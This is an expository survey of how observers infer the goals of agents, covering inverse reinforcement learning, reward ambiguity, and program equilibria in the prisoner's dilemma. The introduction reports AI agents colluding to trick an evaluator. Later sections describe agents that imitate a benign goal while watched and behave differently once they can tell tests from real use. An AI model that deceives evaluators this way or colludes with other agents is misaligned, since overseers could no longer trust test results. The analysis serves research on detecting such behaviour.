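# Detecting the Goals of Other Agents and of One's Own Parts, and the Limits of Mutual Transparency

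## What it means to detect a goal, and what one agent can see of another

Detecting an agent's goal means working out from the available evidence what its choices aim at. People do this with one another mostly by watching and asking. With a software agent, an observer can also copy the program, run it on thousands of invented situations, or read its code, and in principle two programs can read each other's code before either acts. Game theorists use the term mutual transparency when each side has access to the other's inner workings. This raises problems that one-sided inspection does not, because what each agent does may depend on what it finds in the other. Similar questions arise within a single agent if some of its parts pursue their own goals.

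Detecting other agents' goals matters in practice because it bears on trust. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect autonomous software agents to "garner little trust" by default, since their owners can run them from anywhere and create or delete them at will, and the agents themselves may be good at deceiving and at hiding what they do. Without trust, agents miss bargains that would benefit both sides. Reading each other's code might help, though Hammond and colleagues knew of no practical use of the idea when they wrote. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), is motivated by the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reports on these incidents describe agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, some of them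 ending their own runs to get information for others. Textbook game theory would not predict this from self-interested players. Duclaux and colleagues suspect that how much such agents know about one another affects whether they cooperate, but their results concern only small programs in a mathematical game.

### Agents, policies, goals and programs

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the standard picture, in which the agent repeatedly sends an action to the environment and gets an observation back. The agent's policy $\pi$ is the function that takes the history $h$ of everything exchanged so far and gives the next action, $\pi(h)$. Behaviour is the part of $\pi$ that somebody has observed. The policy also covers every history that has never come up, and those are usually the ones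 an observer worries about.

A goal is what the choices aim at. The usual model is a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a number, together with the assumption that the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility:

$$\pi(h) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid h, a\,]$$

Demski and Garrabrant then argue that this picture fails for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, but the picture is good enough for defining terms.

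A program is a text that a machine can run, and running it produces a policy. Two quite different texts can produce the same policy, and a goal need not appear anywhere in the text.

Researchers disagree about whether a system "really" has a goal. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ascribe a goal to a system only when doing so helps predict its behaviour. On that view, a termite colony may have the goal of building a mound even though a single termite does not. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, start from the same view but reach a more sceptical conclusion. They argue that if several ascriptions predict equally well, a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than an underlying property of the system. Even if most of that is right, it can still be useful to ask which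 ascriptions predict well in new situations.

An example shows why detecting a goal is hard. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. We can instead imagine two mice, one that wants cheese and one that wants yellow things but has never encountered any except cheese. Both run through a hundred mazes, each containing one piece of yellow cheese.

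| Maze | Mouse that wants cheese | Mouse that wants yellow things |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow cheese on the left (seen) | goes left | goes left |
| Yellow cheese on the right (seen) | goes right | goes right |
| Yellow sponge on the left, white cheese on the right (never seen) | goes right | goes left |

The two sets of records are indistinguishable. Another hundred thousand mazes of the same kind would not help tell the goals apart, but a single maze with a sponge in it would. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the general problem as distinguishing a goal made up of $n$ conditions from a goal with the same $n$ conditions and one more, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. In some environments, an observer cannot distinguish the candidate goals at all. In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. A mouse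 that seeks the hole and a mouse that wanders at random then do equally well, so an observer cannot tell from the mouse's movements whether it was seeking the hole.

### What one agent can see of another

At minimum, an observer has a record of what the agent has done. The record covers only situations that arose by circumstance or that the agent chose. Suppose a situation consists of ten yes-or-no features, giving 1,024 possible situations, and the agent has two possible actions in each. An observer who has watched the agent in 1,000 of them has still not seen the other 24, so $2^{24}$ policies, about 16.8 million, fit the record perfectly. In practice, observers assume that agents are regular in some way. "It wants cheese" is one such assumption, and it predicts what the agent will do in the 24 unseen situations, though the predictions may be wrong.

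When observers can choose the tests, they can also decide which situations to record. This is usually called black-box access, which means that the observer can give the system inputs and see its outputs, but nothing in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses evidence in AI auditing, stresses that an auditor can then examine situations "that may not have arisen". The sponge maze created such a situation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations of AI models use this kind of access.

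Tests have two weaknesses. First, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast space of inputs, so the result depends on the techniques the evaluator happens to use. The second weakness is more serious when the agent has something to hide. Duclaux and colleagues observe that if one player sees only how the other's program behaves on a set of test inputs, the other player can change what the program does on all remaining inputs without any visible difference. Testing then deters bad behaviour only if the agent cannot tell a test from the real occasion. The claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice therefore looks too strong. The results are faithful for the inputs tested, provided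 the same system is used afterwards, but an agent that recognises tests can behave quite differently on other inputs.

One agent may also be able to see inside another. For an ordinary program, that means seeing its source code, and for a neural network mainly its weights, the learned numbers (often billions of them) that determine its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term white-box access for full access to a system, including its weights, its internal activations and the ability to train it further, and grey-box access for anything partial, such as access to some of the activations. The advantage over testing is that code or weights determine the response to every input, including those that no tester thought of. If a program contains a branch that makes it behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, that branch is in the source code, though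 it may be hard to find. Someone who can read code may be able to understand a short program, but Rajcic and Søgaard call the weights of a language model "unfathomable to the engineer", and an opponent with only an hour to inspect them is unlikely to do better.

None of this helps if the code on display is not the code that runs. Hammond and colleagues briefly raise the worry that the people who deploy an agent might claim to run one kind and run another. Attestation is evidence, usually a signature made by the hardware, that a particular program is the one on the machine. It could rank above source code on the ladder of access, because it assures an observer that the code it has read is the code its opponent runs, but it is also useful with much weaker access. An observer who has never seen the code can learn from attestation that today's program is the one from last week's tests, which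 the tests alone could not show.

Any claim of transparency raises three separate questions: what the agent is shown, what it can conclude from that, and whether what it is shown is what actually runs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies agents whose source code other agents can read. A toy example is DefectBot, whose single instruction is to return "defect" whatever the input. Consider a reader that has DefectBot's full text but accepts only formal proofs and can search only proofs of up to ten characters. It cannot establish that DefectBot will defect, because even that trivial proof is longer than ten characters. With the same text and a limit of a billion characters, it can.

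Critch and colleagues assume that the source code each agent sees is authentic. In their set-up, every agent carries a valid copy of its own source, and the rules of the game give that copy to the opponent. This is reasonable in a mathematical paper, but elsewhere somebody could show an opponent a harmless two-line program and run something else. The opponent would fully understand the program it was shown and still be wrong about what was running.

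### Predicting an action without knowing a goal

DefectBot also shows that behavior can be predicted without any knowledge of goals. Anyone who reads the program knows that it will always defect, but can't tell from it what its author wanted. The author might be greedy, afraid of being cheated, or writing an example for a paper. The program contains no scores and doesn't compare outcomes, so someone searching its text for a goal would find none.

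An observer can also know an agent's goal without being able to explain its behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice racing for the same piece of cheese. One sees the other move away from it. The watching mouse knows that its rival wants the cheese, but cannot tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To infer an action from a goal, an observer also needs to know what the agent believes, what it can do and, if it is dealing with someone else, what it expects of them.

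What an agent needs to know about another agent depends on what it has to decide. A reliable prediction of a program's move is enough to decide whether to cooperate with it in a single game, and several of the most encouraging results about agents that read each other require nothing more. Knowing the other agent's goal matters when that agent will face situations nobody has listed in advance, as when it is given a long task and left alone.

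### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the theory uses the prisoner's dilemma as its test case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the familiar story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, and another about caps that is easier to put numbers on. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it to the other, without knowing what the other will do. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, swapping gives each a net gain of 2. If both keep their caps, neither gains or loses anything. If only one gives a cap away, the giver loses 1 and the other gains 3.

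Giving is the cooperative move and keeping is defection. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Bill defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Other papers use different numbers. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for the lone defector and 0 for the lone cooperator. The argument that follows uses only the order of the four payoffs.

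If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If she defects, he gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Either way he gets 1 more by defecting, so defection strictly dominates cooperation, and his expected payoff from defecting is 1 higher however likely he thinks she is to cooperate. Rose's position is the same as his. Yet if both follow this reasoning they get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

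A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation fails the test, since either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. So does any outcome with one cooperator and one defector, because the cooperator can move from −1 to 0. From mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 0 to −1. That leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium. (All this is for a game played once. If the players expect to meet again, each can punish the other later, which opens a different route to cooperation.)

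Knowing everything Rose wants wouldn't change Bill's comparison, because the argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Even if he knew for certain that she would cooperate, he would defect and take 3. A link between the two choices would change his mind, if it let him expect her to cooperate if he did and to defect if he didn't. There is no such link when neither player sees the other's program, because Bill can switch from giving to keeping and Rose, who has nothing to react to, will do what she would have done anyway.

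When programs can read each other, a player who replaces a cooperative program with a treacherous one also changes what the opponent's program reads, and perhaps what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) argues that concepts such as Nash equilibrium were developed without mutual transparency in mind and may be less relevant to agents that can see each other's code. The definition of Nash equilibrium still works if we apply it to the choice of program instead of the choice of action. A pair of programs that meets this definition is called a program equilibrium, and it can have both players cooperating in a single round.

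## Inferring goals from behaviour

An observer who cannot read an agent's program has to infer its goals from its behaviour, usually with Bayesian methods. The observer gives each candidate goal a probability, estimates how likely the observed action would be under each goal, and shifts probability towards the goals that make the action more likely.

Suppose an agent at a junction turns left with probability 0.9 if it has goal A and 0.4 if it has goal B, and the observer starts at even odds. After three left turns,

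$$P(A \mid \text{three lefts}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9^3}{0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.4^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.793} \approx 0.92$$

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Each left turn multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each right turn multiplies them by 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. One right turn after the three left turns would lower the probability of A to about 0.65. If the agent has goal A and the two probabilities are correct, the observer's confidence in A still approaches 1 over many turns.

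For this calculation, the observer had to supply a list of candidate goals and a model of how an agent with each goal behaves (here, the numbers 0.9 and 0.4). Either can be wrong, and the model is harder to check.

### An agent that imitates another goal

Now suppose an agent with goal B knows that someone is watching and turns left with probability 0.9, as an agent with goal A would. If the observer knows that an agent with goal B would do this, each left turn multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 and each right turn by 0.1/0.1. The observer starts at even odds and stays there, however many turns the agent makes.

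An observer who hasn't thought of imitation does worse. After twenty turns, eighteen of them to the left, the original model gives odds of about 60,000 to one on A, and the agent has goal B. Adding imitation to the list of hypotheses prevents this mistake, but it doesn't reveal the goal:

| Hypothesis | At the start | After three left turns | After very many turns, 90% of them left |
|---|---|---|---|
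| Goal A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Goal B, openly pursued | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Goal B, imitating A | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The evidence rules out open pursuit of B. The other two rows keep the two-to-one ratio they had in the observer's prior.

An imitator usually gives up what it wants at each junction in the hope of a larger gain later. An observer can therefore set up junctions where an agent with goal B would lose a lot by turning left. This works only if the loss exceeds what the agent expects to gain from being trusted, and the observer may not know how much that is. The risk is that the agent will stop imitating A in some situation not yet observed. If it imitated A in every situation forever, it would have A's policy, and few observers would have reason to mind.

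### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and infers the reward function behind it. The standard setting has states, actions, a transition function $\tau$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's objective is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$.

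Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what the various algorithms have in common. Each assumes a behavioural model $f$, which turns any reward function into a policy, and looks for a reward $R$ such that $f(R)$ matches the policy it observes. Three models dominate the field. The simplest assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes:

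$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the agent's expected total discounted reward if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards, and the agent makes fewer mistakes when $\beta$ is larger. With $\beta = 1$, the 0.9 probability of turning left at the junction under goal A means that turning left is worth about 2.2 more than turning right, and the 0.4 probability under goal B means that it is worth about 0.4 less. The third model, maximum causal entropy, adds a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices. Skalse and Abate motivate it with a traveller who picks a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because one missed connection would ruin the faster plan.

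Under any of these models, several rewards usually fit the observed behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every action is optimal, so an observer who assumes only that the agent acts optimally cannot rule out that it wants nothing. Boltzmann rationality rules this out for most policies, since an agent with no preferences would choose uniformly at random. Mistakes are also informative under this model, because an agent makes them less often when they lose more reward.

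Reward shaping is a subtler source of ambiguity. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and define

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount. Suppose a mouse starts at a door and walks down a corridor to a pantry, where it gets a reward of 10 for the cheese and the run ends. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 9 at the door, 10 in the corridor and 0 in the pantry.

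| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Door to corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Corridor to pantry | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Stand still at the door | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 |
| Stand still in the corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Corridor back to door | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 |

A mouse with the original reward loves cheese, while a mouse with the shaped reward gets nothing from cheese and dislikes dawdling and turning back. Both take the same route, and if both are Boltzmann-rational, one makes each mistake as often as the other.

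Actions with uncertain results create a further ambiguity. Suppose pulling a lever delivers cheese half the time and an empty tray otherwise, while leaving the lever alone is worth 0. A mouse that values cheese at 2 and an empty tray at 0 expects a value of 1 from a pull. A mouse that values cheese at −100 and an empty tray at 102 also expects 1, so it pulls just as eagerly.

Skalse and Abate prove that these two transformations account for all of the ambiguity when an agent fits the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model exactly. The remaining candidate rewards all rank every policy in the same order, so an observer who plans to use the inferred reward in the same environment can pick any of them. An optimal policy is less informative, because the observer can at best learn from it which policies are optimal and, outside trivial cases, can't learn how the others rank.

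The ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes. If the lever now delivers cheese 51% of the time, the first mouse expects 1.02 from a pull and the second expects −1.02, so one pulls and the other doesn't, however long they have behaved identically before. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. Shaping terms that cancel exactly at $\gamma = 0.9$ leave a remainder of $0.01\,\Phi$ per step at 0.89, and behaviour at 0.9 puts no limit on the size of $\Phi$. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they are opposites. They show that two rewards that fit the original behaviour perfectly can be at distance 1 after any change in $\tau$, or after any change in $\gamma$ in an environment where actions matter.

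These are worst cases. An observer with sensible priors would reject the idea that a mouse values an empty tray at 102. Observing the agent in several environments also helps, as Cao and colleagues showed in earlier work that Skalse and Abate discuss. For example, a few trials at 51% would distinguish the two mice.

### When the observer is wrong about the agent

All of this assumed that the observer's behavioural model was correct. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when the observer assumes one model and the agent follows another. It defines the assumed model as robust if every reward the observer might infer lies within a chosen distance of the true reward.

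In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate show that assuming perfect optimality is not robust to any error at all. Assuming Boltzmann rationality is more robust, since an observer who gets $\beta$ wrong still ranks all policies correctly. If the observer needs only the optimal policies, the agent doesn't have to follow the Boltzmann formula, provided that it tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often. But if the observer gets $\gamma$ or $\tau$ slightly wrong, none of the three standard models guarantees a distance below 0.5. This matters in practice because researchers often choose $\gamma$ somewhat arbitrarily and cannot easily work out afterwards which value produced a given policy.

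Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any continuous behavioural model, an arbitrarily small disturbance of the observed policy can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. This result is less serious than it sounds, because the proof relies on rewards close to zero, which belong to agents that hardly care what happens, and Skalse and Abate accept that such rewards are unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that wrong models of human irrationality can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

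All three standard models weight a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, but a good deal of psychological evidence suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with weights such as $1/(1+t)$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$, and the later benefits have a reward of $30$. At the start, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better.

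Of three people with the same reward function, one might buy a gym membership and then not exercise, another might foresee this change of mind and never buy it, and a third might have enough resolve to buy it and exercise. An observer who sees the first person and assumes exponential discounting would have to infer that the purchase itself is rewarding. Knowing the discounting rule isn't enough to fix this. Skalse and Abate prove that when agents discount non-exponentially, their behaviour is in general compatible with too many reward functions to identify the correct optimal policy.

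### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot learn both an agent's biases and its goal from its behaviour without further assumptions. They represent an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. They assume the observer already knows the agent's policy $\pi$ in every situation, so more observation cannot help. The observer must then find the right pair among those with $p(R) = \pi$.

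Any reward function $R$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$.

Next, they define the negative of a planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If $p$ is a rational planner and $R$ rewards cheese, the mirror-image agent is penalised for cheese but always chooses the action with the lowest reward, so it also walks straight to the cheese. The two agents make the same choice in every maze, so no test like the sponge maze can tell them apart.

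Scientists often prefer the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, and Armstrong and Mindermann test whether that helps here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Because $\pi$ can be computed from any such pair, no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines zero reward with a planner that always returns $\pi$. Another combines a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. A third reverses both signs, so the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is $-1$ for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

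The last step is to argue that the true pair is longer. A realistic description of a person must include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about which choices count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information that $\pi$ does not, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd pairs.

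This last step is the weakest. They state it as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. The measure also depends on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the true pair is very short, so they restrict their claims to languages that can express simple operations briefly. But the mirror-image argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. The negative of the true pair is longer by little more than two minus signs, whatever the true pair's length, so a preference for simplicity gives almost no reason to think that a person wants something rather than its opposite. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the absurd pairs either.

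An observer can still predict the agent despite this ambiguity, because every compatible pair predicts the same action in every situation. The ambiguity is a problem for someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants or to correct its mistakes. Whatever policy such a helper follows, it falls short under some compatible reward by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

### What extra assumptions can do

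Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable.

Quite modest assumptions narrow the possibilities considerably. Assuming that agents do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the mirror image, in which an agent systematically acts against its own goals. Excluding rewards that an agent gets merely for following its own policy rules out another absurd pairing of a reward with a way of choosing actions.

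Their poker example shows how much the inferred goal depends on these assumptions. Alice holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he has that hand. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the cards, which favour her. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confident manner that he has the winning hand. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. Watching Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards could settle which reward she wants only for an observer who already assumes that she tries to get what she wants.

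If an observer knows that a program searches through its options and picks the one with the highest score, they already know its planner, and only ambiguities such as reward shaping remain. The observer has to estimate a person's planner from data, and Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) had significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn it in a separate step.

The mirror image and the imitator at the junction both make the observed actions exactly as likely as the innocent explanation does, so by Bayes' rule this kind of evidence never changes their probability relative to it. An agent that systematically defeats its own purposes is unlikely to survive or to get through training, so an observer can reasonably give the anti-rational reading a tiny prior probability. But the observer has no similar reason to dismiss imitation when the agent would gain by it.

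### How much depends on the observer's description

If observers have to supply some of the assumptions, a goal may be partly a feature of how they describe the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard use this point to criticise a measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues. On that measure, behaviour is directed towards a utility function $U$ to the extent that the hypothesis that the agent is optimising $U$ predicts the behaviour well. Random behaviour scores lowest, and behaviour in which each action is the only optimal one scores highest.

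The observer has to choose $U$ first, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If $U$ is Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever $\pi$ does, a clockwork toy that always turns left would get the top score. Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, such as the black hole, concern goals that an agent reaches or misses whatever it does. A stone with the goal of getting cheese, for example, would do as well as any stone could. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in the black hole example the modeller decides whether the mouse counts as affecting the utility.

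A method by Everitt and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They first measure an agent's capabilities under controlled conditions, then compare its behaviour on a task with the best it could do given those capabilities. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this could, in theory, handle the stone example.

The conclusion that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively seems too strong for ordinary cases. Two observers who agree on a utility function and a model of the maze will compute the same score. If they disagree about the utility function, a new maze may show which one predicts behaviour better. The score's dependence on the chosen description is harder to remove when two candidate utility functions agree in every possible test, as a reward and its mirror image do.

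### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Often an observer only needs to predict what an agent will do in a new environment, not to know its true goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on an agent's behaviour in environments where nobody has observed it. They assume that the agent is guided by a world model, meaning an internal picture of how its environment works. They present these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone.

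Such a limit can arise even when the observer knows the goal. For example, an animal wants food, and whenever food arrives behind a door, a bell rings and the animal goes to the door. It may believe that the bell brings the food or that the food sets off the bell, and its behaviour so far would be the same either way. If an experimenter then rings the bell by hand, in plain view, the animal will go to the door only if it holds the first belief. Its past behaviour is therefore consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 that it will go. If the experimenter rings by hand in only a tenth of the trials and leaves the rest unchanged, the animal will go to the door in at least 90% of all trials. In this example, the bounds are tight when the new environment is close to the old one and can become useless when it isn't.

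An agent's beliefs about cause and effect also make its goals harder to infer from its behaviour. Suppose an animal wants food but doesn't expect any to come when an experimenter rings a bell. If it stays put when the bell rings, an observer who assumes that it expects food would wrongly conclude that it had lost interest in food.

The bounds apply only to agents that have a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives this assumption some support by proving that if an agent is guaranteed to perform reasonably well across a wide range of tasks, its policy must encode a model of its environment. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe fully, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent that does one narrow job well might have no such model.

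### Several agents at once

When several agents act together, each one's best action depends on what the others do, so an observer has to explain their behaviour jointly. In *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) describe inverse game theory as the problem of inferring agents' reward functions from their behaviour in equilibrium. The observer assumes that no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy, and asks which rewards would make that true.

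Suppose an observer sees Bill and Rose both keep their caps. This is an equilibrium only if Bill does at least as well by keeping his cap as by giving it away when Rose keeps hers. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, since he gets 0 for keeping his cap and −1 for giving it away. But the condition doesn't depend on what Bill would get if Rose gave her cap away. If he valued a swap at 5 and cheating her at 3, he would give his cap if she gave hers, and still keep it if she kept hers. Mutual defection is therefore consistent both with two players who would exploit each other and with two who would rather cooperate but don't expect the other to.

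Sometimes the best evidence about one player's goal is another player's behaviour. Suppose a smuggler chooses between the road and the sea, and a guard can watch only one of them. The guard wants to catch the smuggler and doesn't care where. For the smuggler, a successful trip is worth 3 by road and 1 by sea, and capture is worth 0. In equilibrium, the smuggler takes each route half the time, because otherwise the guard would always watch the more popular one. The guard watches the road three quarters of the time, which gives the smuggler an expected 0.75 on either route. Someone who observed only the smuggler might conclude that the two routes were worth the same, but the guard watches the road three times as often as the sea because a successful trip by road is worth three times as much to the smuggler.

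Çelikok and colleagues show that the same methods can be necessary for a single agent with limited abilities. In their example, a captain can sail to ports worth 10, 5 or 1, and dangerous waters carry a penalty of 100. The best plan is an exact course to the port worth 10, but the captain is under strain and expects to make errors, so he or she takes a route with more room for error to the port worth 5. An algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour will reject the captain's true reward, even with unlimited data, because the exact course would have been better under that reward.

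Çelikok and colleagues instead model the captain as weighing reward against the mental effort of departing from habit. Problems of this form are mathematically equivalent to a game in which each player's reward depends on how a large population behaves. The rewards that fit the observed behaviour are those under which no player could gain by deviating while the rest of the population behaved as observed.

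Adding real opponents makes the calculations much harder. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that for one standard method for games in which decisions depend on each other, the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The assumption of equilibrium is also a model of behaviour, and it is wrong if either the smuggler or the guard has not correctly anticipated what the other will do. If the smuggler has misjudged how often the guard watches the road, the same record of trips could come from quite different values, and the observer would have to know what each of them believed about the other.

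## When each agent is trying to predict the other

Someone who studies the smuggler and the guard from outside has no effect on either of them. The smuggler and the guard have a harder task, because each is trying to predict someone who is trying to predict them.

Matching pennies is the simplest game of this kind. Bill and Rose each put down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. If the coins match, Rose pays Bill a dollar, and if they differ, he pays her one.

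Suppose they leave the game to deterministic programs, which always do the same thing in the same situation. Each program predicts the other's move and makes the best reply. Bill's program plays the move it predicts for Rose's, and Rose's plays the opposite of the move it predicts for Bill's. If both predictions were correct, the moves would be both the same and different, so at least one prediction must be wrong. When the coins match, only Rose's program has mispredicted, and when they differ, only Bill's has.

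This argument holds however clever the programs are and however much they know, even if they have each other's full source code and know each other's payoffs exactly. It depends on the players' interests conflicting and on both programs acting on a definite prediction. If both players wanted to match, both programs could correctly predict heads and play heads. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each program can correctly predict that the other will defect, and defect in response.

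Similar reasoning shows that no program can predict all others. Suppose a predictor takes the text of any program and always returns a forecast of its move. A program can contain a complete copy of its own text, by a trick called quining, so Rose can write one that runs the predictor on its own text and then does the opposite of the forecast, which makes the forecast wrong. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. Ken Binmore (1987) and David Canning (1992) gave early versions of it for games played by computing machines.

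### Running the other program takes time

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. Let Bill's program take $t_B$ steps and Rose's $t_R$. If each runs the other to the end before it moves, then

$$t_B \ge t_R + 1 \quad\text{and}\quad t_R \ge t_B + 1,$$

which together give $t_B \ge t_B + 2$. No finite numbers satisfy this. In practice, Bill's program would start a copy of Rose's, which would start a copy of Bill's, and neither would ever move. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups holds poison by reasoning about what his opponent expects him to think.

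If the rules allow Bill's program a thousand steps and Rose's a million, hers can simulate his to the end and beat it every time. If both programs have the same limit, neither can be sure of finishing its simulation of the other.

The time argument applies only to complete simulation. A program might detect from the other's code that its only instruction is to return heads, and programs that stop simulating at random also avoid the regress. But two deterministic programs still can't both predict correctly in matching pennies, because the earlier contradiction doesn't depend on how they make their predictions.

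Bill and Rose can avoid this problem by randomising. If both toss their coins, each can correctly predict that the other will play heads with probability 0.5, even though neither can predict the next toss. From here on, predicting a player means getting these probabilities approximately right.

Players who maximise their expected payoff are willing to randomise only when both moves are worth the same to them. Suppose Bill gets 2 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and 0 otherwise. If Rose plays heads with probability $q$, heads is worth $2q$ to him and tails is worth $1-q$, so he is indifferent only at $q = 1/3$. Rose's equilibrium probability therefore depends on Bill's payoffs, much as the guard's choices depended on the smuggler's. She can't calculate it without knowing his payoffs, though she might hope to learn how to play from experience.

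### Learning to predict through repeated play

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which players learn to predict each other. The players repeat a game indefinitely, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each starts with a probability distribution over the strategies that the others might follow in the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays to maximise expected payoff under those beliefs. If each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, the players' predictions become accurate over time and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

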